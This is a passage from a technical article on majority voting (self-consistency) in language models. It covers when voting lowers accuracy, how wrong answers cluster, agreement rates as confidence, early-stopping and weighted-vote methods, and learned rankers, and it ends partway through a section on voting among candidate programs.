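| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 112 (56.6%) | 130 (65.7%) |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions, because the most a question can lose is less than the most it can gain. A question can't lose more than its single-sample accuracy, which is below 50%, and often far below, when a wrong answer is the most probable one. But if the correct answer is the most probable one, even at only 34%, accuracy can rise by 66 points. Suppose a very large vote lowers accuracy from 10% to 0% on six questions and raises it from 60% to 100% on four others. Average accuracy across the ten then rises from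 30% to 40%.

Majority voting suits someone who cares about the total score. But a developer who uses each majority answer as a pseudo-label will get wrong labels on hard questions more often than if they used a single sample.

GPQA's questions come with wrong options that experts wrote to be plausible, which makes a popular wrong answer more likely. Llama-3-8B scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The rise in Qwen's average came entirely from 47 questions that Bahuguna had used for exploration, which were easier for the model. On the other 151, which he had reserved to test his predictions, Qwen's average stayed at 31.8%, but the predicted harm did appear, on 60.3% of the questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

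Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, but he could not get enough complete answers from them through commercial services on his budget. Althoubi's evidence on such models is indirect. For each of five tests, he counted the questions on which fewer than half of a model's eight samples were correct, because these are the main questions on which a vote is at risk. When he switched reasoning on in the two Qwen3 models, the average share of such questions fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. So the harm probably affects a much smaller share of questions for reasoning models, at least on the easier tests. The improvement was smallest on GPQA Diamond, where the 8-billion-parameter model's share fell only by a factor of 1.4.

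In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two models with a billion parameters or fewer, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They ran each at 16-bit precision and in a compressed 4-bit version, on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500, and compared greedy decoding with a vote among five sampled answers. Depending on the combination of model, precision and dataset, the greedy answer was correct and the vote wrong on 3% to 10.5% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 4% to 12.5%. Voting was more accurate in seven of the eight combinations, by 1.5 to 7 percentage points. In the eighth, the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, voting lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%, a difference of six questions in a single run, which could easily be chance.

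The votes in these tests were very close. Five samples from the uncompressed Qwen model gave 3.8 different answers on average, and on 72% of the questions the winning answer had at most two votes. The same was true of 80% to 90% of the harmful votes, and in 42% to 67% of them the correct answer had also received at least one vote. Yang and colleagues infer that drawing more samples is not the obvious remedy, but the formula for U makes this less clear. An answer that wins with two votes out of five may well not be the model's most probable answer, and in that case more samples would correct the result. Five samples per question are too few to distinguish these unlucky draws from cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong.

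### How far wrong answers scatter

Voting works for a model that is usually wrong only if its mistakes point in different directions. The original paper by Wang and colleagues put this forward as a hypothesis, namely that correct reasoning tends to agree on the final answer more than incorrect reasoning does. Althoubi measured the scatter directly. If a question has n wrong samples and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, his collision index is

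C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the chance that two different wrong samples, picked at random, have the same answer. In the first vote on the pencil problem, the wrong answers were 16 and 4, so the index is 0. If the wrong answers had been 16, 16 and 4, it would be one third. The table gives the average index for the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off and on.

| Test | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
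|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Wrong answers coincide much more often on GPQA Diamond than on AIME, partly because each GPQA question has only three possible wrong answers and each AIME question has 999. Mistakes spread evenly across the three wrong options on GPQA would give an index of 0.33, but the observed values are about twice that. The hypothesis from 2022 therefore holds fairly well for open-ended mathematics and poorly for multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong options.

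Reasoning raised the index in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. Because the models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, the two averages come from different sets of questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both settings had at least two wrong samples, and the index was higher with reasoning in all nine cases that had enough questions left. The estimates for single tests are imprecise, but the direction is consistent. With reasoning, the vote can go wrong on fewer questions, but the mistakes on those questions are more alike. These two effects roughly cancel in his data, which helps to explain why voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 with or without reasoning.

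*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) measures how much of the agreement on wrong answers the model's fixed preferences explain. It starts from the agreement expected if mistakes were spread evenly, so that with a single-sample accuracy of p and C options, each wrong option would get (1 − p)/(C − 1) of the samples. It then estimates the model's preference among the options on each question from the model's other runs, and calculates how much agreement it alone would produce. That preference accounted for nearly all the agreement on wrong answers in the open models, but left a larger part unexplained in the leading commercial models. The paper describes agreement as evidence of varying strength that does not guarantee a correct answer.

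### The agreement rate as a confidence score

For agreement to work as a filter, the majority answer must usually be right, and it must be more likely to be right when agreement is high. Wang and colleagues found early evidence for the second condition on GSM8K. They plotted accuracy against the share of samples that agreed with the majority answer and found the two "highly correlated", though they gave no coefficient. They suggested using low agreement as a sign of low model confidence.

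In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that vote share correlates with accuracy for small Llama-3 models. The correlation was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on the harder MATH problems and 0.92 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The measure is Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. It compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect response and, leaving ties aside, equals the share of pairs in which the correct response has more votes minus the share in which the incorrect one does. A value of 0.8 means that the correct response has more votes in about nine pairs out of ten. On GSM8K, the correlation rose from 0.39 with two samples to 0.65 with four and 0.89 with 16, since answers rarely collect several votes when there are only a few samples.

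Prasad and colleagues calculated these values using only the most and least frequent responses to each question. An answer that came up once in eight samples is usually wrong, so it is fairly easy to tell apart from the majority answer. This comparison suits their method, which trains a model to prefer the most frequent response over the least frequent. But a developer filtering data needs to know whether a majority answer with 90% of the votes is more reliable than one with 60%, and these values don't measure that.

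On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna made that comparison by grouping the questions according to the agreement rate.

| Agreement rate | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Majority answer correct | Llama-3-8B: questions | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Qwen's answers were more often correct when agreement was high, but almost half of its high-agreement answers were still wrong. High agreement made no visible difference for Llama. The majority answer was correct on ten of the 35 questions in Llama's top agreement group, which is too small a sample to show that high agreement was a bad sign. Bahuguna says he can't explain why agreement failed here. Guessing may be part of the reason in Llama's case, since a model that doesn't know the answer can still strongly prefer one option.

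Larger models can also agree on wrong answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Participants in a graduate course, 53 in all, had collected 50 samples per question. The last two columns of the table show how often the majority answer was wrong on all GPQA questions and on those with at least 80% agreement.

| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong, all results | Wrong, high agreement |
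|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers, but its agreement was the least informative. Selecting its high-agreement answers lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, the error rate fell from 42% to 28%. Across all conditions, the rank correlation between the agreement rate and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. Agreement was therefore a somewhat better guide on AIME, where answers are numbers, than on GPQA, where they are one of four letters.

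Some of the agreement on GPQA seems to have come from the model favouring certain positions in the list of options, a habit that produces agreement on any question. When a control experiment changed the order of the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, according to Althoubi's summary. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (89% against 82%), but both models were right 48% of the time.

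Models newer than GPT-4.1 make far fewer mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, and they answered about nine in ten correctly. The experiment varied each prompt instead of repeating it, for example by rewording the question, translating it or relabelling the options. Bahuguna cites its main result, that 60% of all errors occurred on questions where at least 80% of the answers agreed. In most of these, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

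Even with that figure, most of the answers that pass a filter can be correct. Out of 1,000 questions, such a model would get about 100 wrong, 60 of them with high agreement. If all 900 correct answers also had high agreement, 960 answers would pass the filter, and 60 of them, or about 6%, would be wrong. Most of the answers that pass are right because the model was already right on 90% of the questions. The filter removes at most 40 of the 100 errors, and repeated sampling cannot reveal the rest because the model gives those wrong answers consistently.

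Discarding answers when runs disagree can improve accuracy more than voting. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested agents, programs that let a model take many actions in a row, built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Llama models. Each agent did every task three times. Voting raised accuracy by 0 to 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered tasks by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left around 40% of the tasks unanswered. A wrong action early in a run tends to lead to a wrong result, and neither method helps when all three runs start with the same mistake. This was common with Claude, where 61% of the errors were consistent across runs.

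A developer who filters training data can often discard 40% of it, whereas a service that answers users usually can't discard that share of its answers. The accuracy of the remaining data depends on the model and the type of question. With an agreement threshold that works on school mathematics, nearly half the accepted answers may be wrong on graduate science, so developers need some questions with known answers from the same field to set the threshold.

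### Errors shared between samples and between models

The samples are independent only in the sense that, given the question, one sample's random choices don't affect another's, which is all the binomial formula requires. But every sample comes from the same model and prompt, so anything wrong with either affects them all. Drawing a hundred samples can give a precise estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but the samples don't separately check whether that answer is correct.

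*FinVeriQA* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model answered financial questions from passages that a search program had retrieved, with five samples per question. With correct passages, the agreement rate averaged 0.55. When the experimenters put wrong figures into the passages, the agreement rate was 0.59 and accuracy fell to zero, because all five samples used the same wrong number. Checking the answers against the passages flagged only 35% of the wrong ones, since the false figure was in the text. Checking against an independent source caught considerably more.

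Asking several different models removes only some of these shared causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so the two models would pick the same one a third of the time by chance, but they did so substantially more often. Two related Llama models picked the same wrong option 97% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Ding found a similar overlap between GPT and Claude models on GPQA, but only for the two smaller pairs.

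*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the whole gap to shared errors, but part of it probably arises because the vote gives weak models the same weight as strong ones, as with PaLM and LaMDA in 2022. Ma and Zhang found that a second model's answers could improve on the majority vote of a weaker model, but they could not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

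## Stopping early and weighting the votes

A plain vote draws the same number of samples for every question, although some votes are settled after a handful and others are still close after 40. It also counts every solution equally, however careless the reasoning. Researchers have tried to address the first problem by stopping early and the second by weighting the votes. Stopping early saves samples, but it can correct a wrong majority only by luck, because it does not change which answer the model tends to give. Weighting the votes can correct a wrong majority if correct solutions tend to get higher weights than wrong ones.

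### Stopping when the lead is clear

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a method called Adaptive-Consistency, which decides after each sample whether to draw another. The program

1. draws a sample and adds its final answer to the counts,
2. calculates how likely it is that the leading answer is really more probable than the runner-up,
3. stops if that probability is above 0.95 or if it has reached 40 samples, and otherwise draws again.

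The calculation in step 2 uses only the votes for the two leading answers, v₁ and v₂. Let θ be the leader's share of the probability that the model gives to these two answers. If the model answers 14 half of the time and 16 a quarter of the time, θ is ⅔. The leader is really ahead if θ is above ½. Before any votes, the method treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After the votes, the probability density of θ is proportional to

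θ^v₁ × (1 − θ)^v₂

This is the Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1, and the probability in step 2 is its mass above ½.

If all n samples agree, the density is (n + 1)θⁿ, and the area under it above ½ is 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹. Three unanimous votes give 0.938, which is just too low, and four give 0.969, so the program stops after four. The table shows how many votes the leading answer needs if some samples disagree.

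| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Probability that the leader is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.954 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.962 |

In the original vote on the pencil problem, 14 led by three votes to one. That gives a probability of only 0.81, so the program would continue sampling. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried an exact calculation that includes all the answers. It performed about as well but took 101 milliseconds instead of 0.03. Both times are negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a solution.

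When the program stops at the 0.95 threshold, the chance that it has picked the model's less probable answer can exceed 5% on a particular question. Suppose the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The first four samples all agree with probability 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴, or 15.5%, and in about one in six of those cases they agree on the less probable answer. The calculated probability is still 0.969 because it averages over all possible values of θ, including those near 0 or 1, for which four matching samples almost always give the more probable answer. The program also checks the threshold after every sample, which gives it more chances to stop too early.

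These mistakes lower accuracy only slightly in practice. The table gives averages over the test sets for each model. The fixed number of samples is higher for code-davinci-002 because its tests included programming tasks, which used 50 to 1,000 samples each.

| Model | Samples, fixed | Samples, adaptive | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40 | 10.0 | 76.4% | 76.2% |
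| Vicuna-13B | 40 | 21.7 | 54.0% | 54.1% |
| code-davinci-002 | 104.1 | 49.4 | 69.7% | 69.8% |

The saving was largest, a factor of 7.9, on a test of true-or-false expressions. Adaptive stopping can also raise accuracy with the same total number of samples, since it moves samples from easy questions to hard ones. It was about 3 percentage points more accurate on GSM8K than a vote with a fixed number of samples, when both averaged ten samples per question.

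Early-stopping self-consistency, which Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, uses a simpler test. It draws samples in windows of five, or eight for the MATH problems, and stops when all the answers in a window match. If that never happens, it takes an ordinary vote at 40 or 64 samples. It can request a whole window at once, whereas Adaptive-Consistency has to wait for each sample before deciding whether to draw another.

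If the model gives answer a with probability pₐ, a window of w samples is unanimous with probability Σₐ pₐʷ. With windows of five samples and two possible answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a window is unanimous 59% of the time, and the program uses about eight of its 40 samples on average. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a window is unanimous only 9% of the time, and the average rises to about 30 samples. In the experiments, GPT-4 also needed fewer samples on the easier problems. It needed 8.0 samples instead of 40 on GSM8K, where its accuracy stayed at 89.3%, and 42.4 instead of 64 on the harder MATH problems. Llama-2-7B, which solved under 8% of the MATH problems, needed 62.5 of 64 samples because its answers rarely agreed.

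Any answer other than the model's most probable one has a probability of at most ½, so the chance that it fills a given window of eight is at most 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Li and colleagues used a normal approximation and got 0.2%. With windows of five, the limit is 3.1%. A question can go through as many as eight windows, so the overall risk can be higher.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) also varies the kind of solution, alternating between written reasoning and short programs. Sampling can stop when the two kinds agree, or when the Beta test shows that one answer dominates without such agreement. An arithmetic error in written reasoning is unlikely to recur in a program, though the model can misread the question in the same way for both.

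### Spreading a budget over many questions

A developer with thousands of questions usually has a total budget and must decide where extra samples will do the most good. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025) work this out in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They call a question aligned if the model's most probable answer is correct, and misaligned otherwise. On an aligned question, the chance that a vote of x samples is wrong shrinks roughly as exp(−mx), where the margin m depends on the probabilities of the two leading answers:

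m = (√p₁ − √p₂)²

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, m is 0.40. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, m is only 0.020, so the vote needs about 20 times as many samples to be as reliable.

If the developer knew every margin in advance, the best allocation would follow from a short calculation. One more sample on a question lowers its error by about m × exp(−mx). The total error is lowest when this gain has the same value, λ, on every question that gets samples, because otherwise moving a sample from one question to another would help. Solving for x gives

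x = ln(m/λ) / m if m is at least λ, and x = 0 otherwise

The size of the budget determines λ. If λ is 0.01, a question with a margin of 0.40 gets nine samples and one with a margin of 0.020 gets 35. A question with a margin of 0.005 gets none, because the samples it would need would help more on other questions, though in practice it still needs one sample to have an answer. Under Feng and colleagues' model of a typical dataset, halving the remaining error takes four times as many samples if every question gets the same number, but about twice as many with the best allocation.

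Nobody knows the margins in advance, so a program has to estimate them as it samples. Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, samples next from the question whose vote looks least settled. It first ranks questions mainly by the probability that Adaptive-Consistency uses, then gradually shifts to a stricter test that accounts for the number of possible answers. On average it needed 6.8 times fewer samples than a plain vote. One of the main comparisons measures how fast the vote converges on aligned questions, but a developer cannot identify those questions without knowing the correct answers. On full multiple-choice tests, accuracy often rose and fell as samples were added, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a larger share of misaligned questions.

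*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures success by the self-consistency rate, which is how often a small vote returns the same answer as an unlimited one. If all the questions are available at the start, the program keeps a running estimate of the answer probabilities for each question and gives the next sample to the one where it could help most. If questions arrive one at a time, the program draws four samples from each and checks whether they all agree or split, for instance, three to one or two to two. It then sets the rest of that question's budget at once, using data from earlier questions with similar splits. On GPQA, matching the full-budget vote on every question took up to 75% fewer samples than an equal allocation when all the questions were available at the start, and up to 55% fewer when they arrived one at a time.

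*Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) applies the same idea to a test that mixes several subjects. Accuracy was 70.7% with one sample per question and 74.6% with 16. Continuing to sample when the vote was close raised accuracy to 77.3%, but this took an average of about 63 samples per question, so part of the improvement comes from the extra samples.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *Which Answers Agree?* that developers need to store each solution's answer, not just whether it was correct, to find out whether sampling more solutions would improve accuracy. Suppose a log records only that eight of 20 solutions to a question were correct. A vote among nine of the 20 would be right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong solutions all gave the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they gave 12 different answers.

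### What a stopping guarantee covers

Adaptive-Consistency's 0.95 is an average over possible questions. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives a rule whose error limit holds for each question, however often the program checks the vote. The program keeps a score that starts at 1. Before each sample, it records the leading answer and the runner-up. It then multiplies the score by 2θ if the sample matches the leader, or by 2(1 − θ) if it matches the runner-up, where θ is a number above ½ chosen beforehand. With θ = 0.75, the factors are 1.5 and 0.5.

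If the two answers are equally probable, the average factor is 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality shows that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, and it is no higher if the leader is really the less probable answer. A program that waits for a score of 20 therefore keeps the risk of error in this comparison to at most 5%. With a factor of 1.5, reaching 20 takes eight votes in a row for an established leader, since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. A guarantee for every question therefore takes more samples than Adaptive-Consistency, which can stop after four unanimous votes.

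A second score compares the leader with the combined total of all answers outside the top two, and the program stops only when both scores are high enough. This rule can be too strict. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong ones have 0.1 each, the correct answer is well ahead of every rival, but the six wrong answers outside the top two add up to 0.6, so the second score will tend to fall. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also describe a general version that compares the leader with more rivals individually. Another method, *CITE*, tests whether an answer chosen in advance is the single most probable one, even if the set of possible answers is unknown. This is "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness", according to its summary.

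That distinction applies to every stopping rule described so far. Suppose a model answers 16 to the pencil problem 95% of the time. In 81% of runs, Adaptive-Consistency would stop after four samples, all of them 16, with a calculated probability of 0.969. The more consistently the model makes a mistake, the sooner the program stops. Aggarwal and colleagues list this among their method's limitations and expect it to fail wherever self-consistency does. Likewise, when *PETS* reaches a perfect self-consistency rate on GPQA, it has reproduced every answer of the full vote, including the wrong ones. For this reason, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calibrates its stopping rule on questions with known answers.

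*When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested how well agreement could guide the number of samples to draw on GPQA Diamond, where voting had lowered the chance of a correct answer on most questions. The program drew eight samples, returned the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted with 64 samples. Compared with always voting with 64, this used 63% of the samples for Qwen2.5-7B and 71% for Llama-3-8B, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points for both models. But agreement gave almost no help in deciding which votes to trust. None of the 22 settings that Bahuguna tried was meaningfully more accurate than always voting with 64, although using the best number of samples for each question, if it were known, could probably have gained Qwen 10 to 12 points over a single sample.

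### Weighting the votes

A correct answer often appears among the samples without winning. With enough samples, this becomes almost certain if the model favours a wrong answer but sometimes gives the correct one, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves. A weighted vote tries to recover such answers by giving sample i a weight wᵢ:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ × 1(aᵢ = a)

A weighted vote with equal weights is the same as the ordinary vote. Suppose five samples for the pencil problem give 16, 16, 16, 14 and 14, and a scoring method assigns them confidences of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The answer 16 wins the ordinary vote by three to two, but the confidences add up to 1.0 for 16 and 1.7 for 14, so the weighted vote returns 14, the correct answer. Bad weights can also make a wrong answer win, for example if three correct solutions have a confidence of 0.3 each and a single wrong one has 0.95.

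Liu and colleagues also show that, with unlimited samples, a weighted vote returns the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight. A correct answer with a probability of 0.3 can therefore beat a wrong one with a probability of 0.4 if its solutions have an average weight more than a third higher. Without weighting, taking more samples would make the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

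Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, have the model assess its own solutions. To show how this could reduce the number of samples needed, they use the example of a question with two possible answers that a model gets right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If correct solutions had twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten samples would be enough, because the correct answer would win with just over a third of them.

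Their method, CISC, converts the raw confidence scores cᵢ into weights with the same formula that turns a model's token scores into probabilities:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

A high temperature T turns the vote into a plain count, and a very low T gives almost all the weight to the sample with the highest confidence. The table applies the formula to the example above.

| Weights | Share for 16 | Share for 14 | Winner |
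|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 40% | 16 |
| T = 2 | 54% | 46% | 16 |
| T = 1 | 47% | 53% | 14 |
| T = 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 14 |

Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T for each model and confidence method using a tenth of their questions and the known answers, so the method needs some labeled data.

P(True) was the best of several methods compared for obtaining the confidence. The model reads its finished solution and rates it as 0 or 1, and the program uses the probability of the token "1" as the score. This adds about 20 tokens of input and one of output to a solution of several hundred tokens. Averaged over nine open models and four test sets, a weighted vote of ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote of 18.6, a 46% reduction in samples. The reduction was 30% when the model was asked to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and 31% when the score was the probability of the whole solution.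 With ten samples in both votes, P(True) raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, so the benefit is mostly that fewer samples are needed.

In 2022, weighting votes by length-normalised probability did no better than counting them, because the probabilities were nearly the same for every solution. A low temperature enlarges these differences, which may explain why Taubenfeld and colleagues benefited more from weighting.

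Filtering is an extreme form of weighting that gives some solutions a weight of zero. In the example, a minimum confidence of 0.5 would remove all three votes for 16. DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues propose in their work on large votes, calculates confidence from the token probabilities within the reasoning. It discards low-confidence solutions before the vote and can also stop generating one partway, which saves tokens. But any filter based only on confidence will keep a wrong solution that the model wrote with high confidence.

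*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines weighting with early stopping. Its method accepts the first sample if its confidence is above a calibrated threshold. Otherwise, it continues sampling with a version of the Beta test in which confident solutions count as more than one vote. With the small model Gemma-3-4B-it on GSM8K, this reduced computation by up to 70% compared with a plain vote, at the same accuracy.

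### Confidence within a question and across questions

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confidence tends to be higher for right solutions than for wrong solutions to the same question. Multiplying all the weights on a question by the same positive number doesn't change the winner, so a score that depends only on the question's difficulty can't help choose among the samples.

Taubenfeld and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are right, without improving a weighted vote. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and every solution has a confidence of 0.95 on an easy question and 0.05 on a hard one. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, correct solutions have an average confidence of 0.905 and wrong ones 0.095. But all solutions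 to the same question have the same confidence, so a weighted vote gives the same result as a plain one.

To measure the useful part of a confidence score, they take all pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question and count how often the correct one has the higher confidence. They call this within-question discrimination. A random score would get 50%. The table compares it with calibration error, for which lower is better, and with the saving from a weighted vote of ten samples.

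| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the solution | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated confidence score saved the fewest samples. Ranking the scores by samples saved gives the same order as ranking them by within-question discrimination, which measures how often a score is higher for a correct solution than for an incorrect one to the same question. Even P(True) is higher for the correct solution in only about five of every eight such pairs, so it helps most when the vote is already close.

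On harder questions, a similar signal can disappear. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna measured Qwen2.5-7B's confidence when it wrote its answer. GPQA answers are single letters, so he took the log probability of the letter the model wrote and subtracted that of the next most probable option. This answer-token margin is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A margin of 10 nats means that the chosen letter was about 22,000 times as probable as the next.

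With 64 new samples per question, he compared how often correct and incorrect samples had a margin above 10 nats.

| Comparison | Difference, correct minus incorrect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples pooled | +0.059 | +0.016 to +0.099 |
| Within each question, then averaged | −0.014 | −0.050 to +0.022 |

In the pooled data, 82.0% of the correct samples and 76.2% of the incorrect ones had margins above 10 nats, so a high margin is weak evidence that an answer is right if nothing else is known about the question. When correct and incorrect samples are compared within the same question, using the 186 questions that had both, the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Pooling can create a difference if the model is both more certain and more often right on some questions than on others, as in the thought experiment.

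The margin seems to carry so little information within a question because the model is nearly always certain by the time it writes the letter. Bahuguna fixed a prediction about this in advance and tested it on 69 questions he had not yet examined. Even samples that contradicted the majority answer had a typical margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. He infers that the reasoning has already determined the answer by then, so the differences between samples arise earlier in the text. Averaging the uncertainty over the whole solution doesn't solve the problem either, because with about 600 tokens per solution, the average mostly reflects how the reasoning is worded.

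This evidence comes from one small model on one test, and Bahuguna did not run a vote weighted by the margin. The evidence also doesn't contradict the results for P(True), which has the model reread a finished solution instead of measuring its certainty about one letter. Other information in the reasoning may also help. Bahuguna cites an experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut reasoning off partway and had the model write the rest again. In all 20 combinations of model and test, the model reached the same answer again more often when the original solution was correct, although the strength of the signal varied widely.

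### Learned rankers and verifiers

A single confidence score is often too weak to overturn a false majority, so some methods learn to combine several signals. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) present one of them, Ranking-Improved Self-Consistency (RISC), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*. They train a small ranking program on questions with known answers. For each candidate answer, it uses five features:

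- the length of the answer in characters,
- its number of votes divided by the leader's,
- how close its meaning is to the vote-weighted average of all the answers,
- how well the least typical step in each solution fits the rest of that solution,
- how many intermediate stages the solutions with this answer have in common.

In one of their examples, the model was asked who wrote the novel *Intensity* and answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the correct author, 42 times. King's name was also slightly closer to the average meaning of the answers, so neither that feature nor the count would pick Koontz by itself. The features can be more useful in combination. On this type of question, the trained ranker gave more weight to an answer's closeness to the average when the answer wasn't the most frequent one.

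Marina and colleagues tested RISC with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 and two sets of factual questions. The factual sets were PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, and HotpotQA, which they used without its supporting documents. The accuracy gains in the table are relative to a plain vote with the same number of samples.

| Test | Samples saved with a budget of 10 | Relative accuracy gain with 99 samples |
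|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 71% | 6.8% |
| HotpotQA | 50% | 8.0% |
| MATH-500 | 29% | 3.6% |

On PopQA, RISC with 18 samples was more accurate than a plain vote with 99, so it found correct answers that more voting would not have recovered. RISC also did better than CISC over most of the range of sample sizes.

The ranker's accuracy depends on how closely its training questions resemble the test questions. When trained and tested on MATH-500, it averaged 59.8% accuracy. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 52.4% when it was trained on PopQA instead, and 49.9% when it was trained on HotpotQA. Transfer between PopQA and HotpotQA, which both contain factual questions, worked much better. Even with suitable training, RISC often failed to pick a correct answer that was among the samples.

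A verifier judges each solution by its content. Marina and colleagues explain that some verifiers give the whole solution one score, while others, known as process reward models, score each reasoning step. In best-of-N selection, the program draws N solutions and returns the one with the highest score, regardless of how many others agree. The program can also weight each solution's vote by its score and return the answer with the highest total. A single overrated solution is then less likely to win, because its score has to exceed the combined scores of the solutions that reached another answer.

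A good verifier can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites analyses in which the number of samples needed for a vote grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two leading answers, while for best-of-N with a verifier it grows only with the inverse of the gap. If the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, a vote needs about 100 times as many samples and best-of-N about ten times as many. Liu and colleagues object that verifiers can misjudge questions that are complex or unlike their training data, and that they take extra resources to train and run.

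In *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use judgments of the reasoning to decide both when to stop sampling and which solution to return. Their method estimates the quality of each solution with a trained network, according to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026). Unlike counting answers, it can therefore treat two solutions with the same final answer differently.

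## Measuring agreement when answers are free text

Voting requires final answers that a program can extract and compare. Summaries, explanations, biographies and computer code have no such answer. If a model writes ten summaries of the same report and no two have the same wording, an exact-match vote counts ten different answers. The agreement rate is 10% whether the summaries make the same points or contradict each other. Voting on free text therefore needs another way to decide when two outputs count as the same.

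### Running candidate programs

Code is the easiest case, because a computer can run it. In execution-based voting, software runs all the candidate programs on the same inputs, groups those that produce the same outputs and returns a program from the largest group. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest number in a list, and a model writes three programs.

| Candidate | Method | Output for 3, 7, 5 | Output for 7, 7, 5 |
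|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the list and returns the second number from the end | 5 | 7 |
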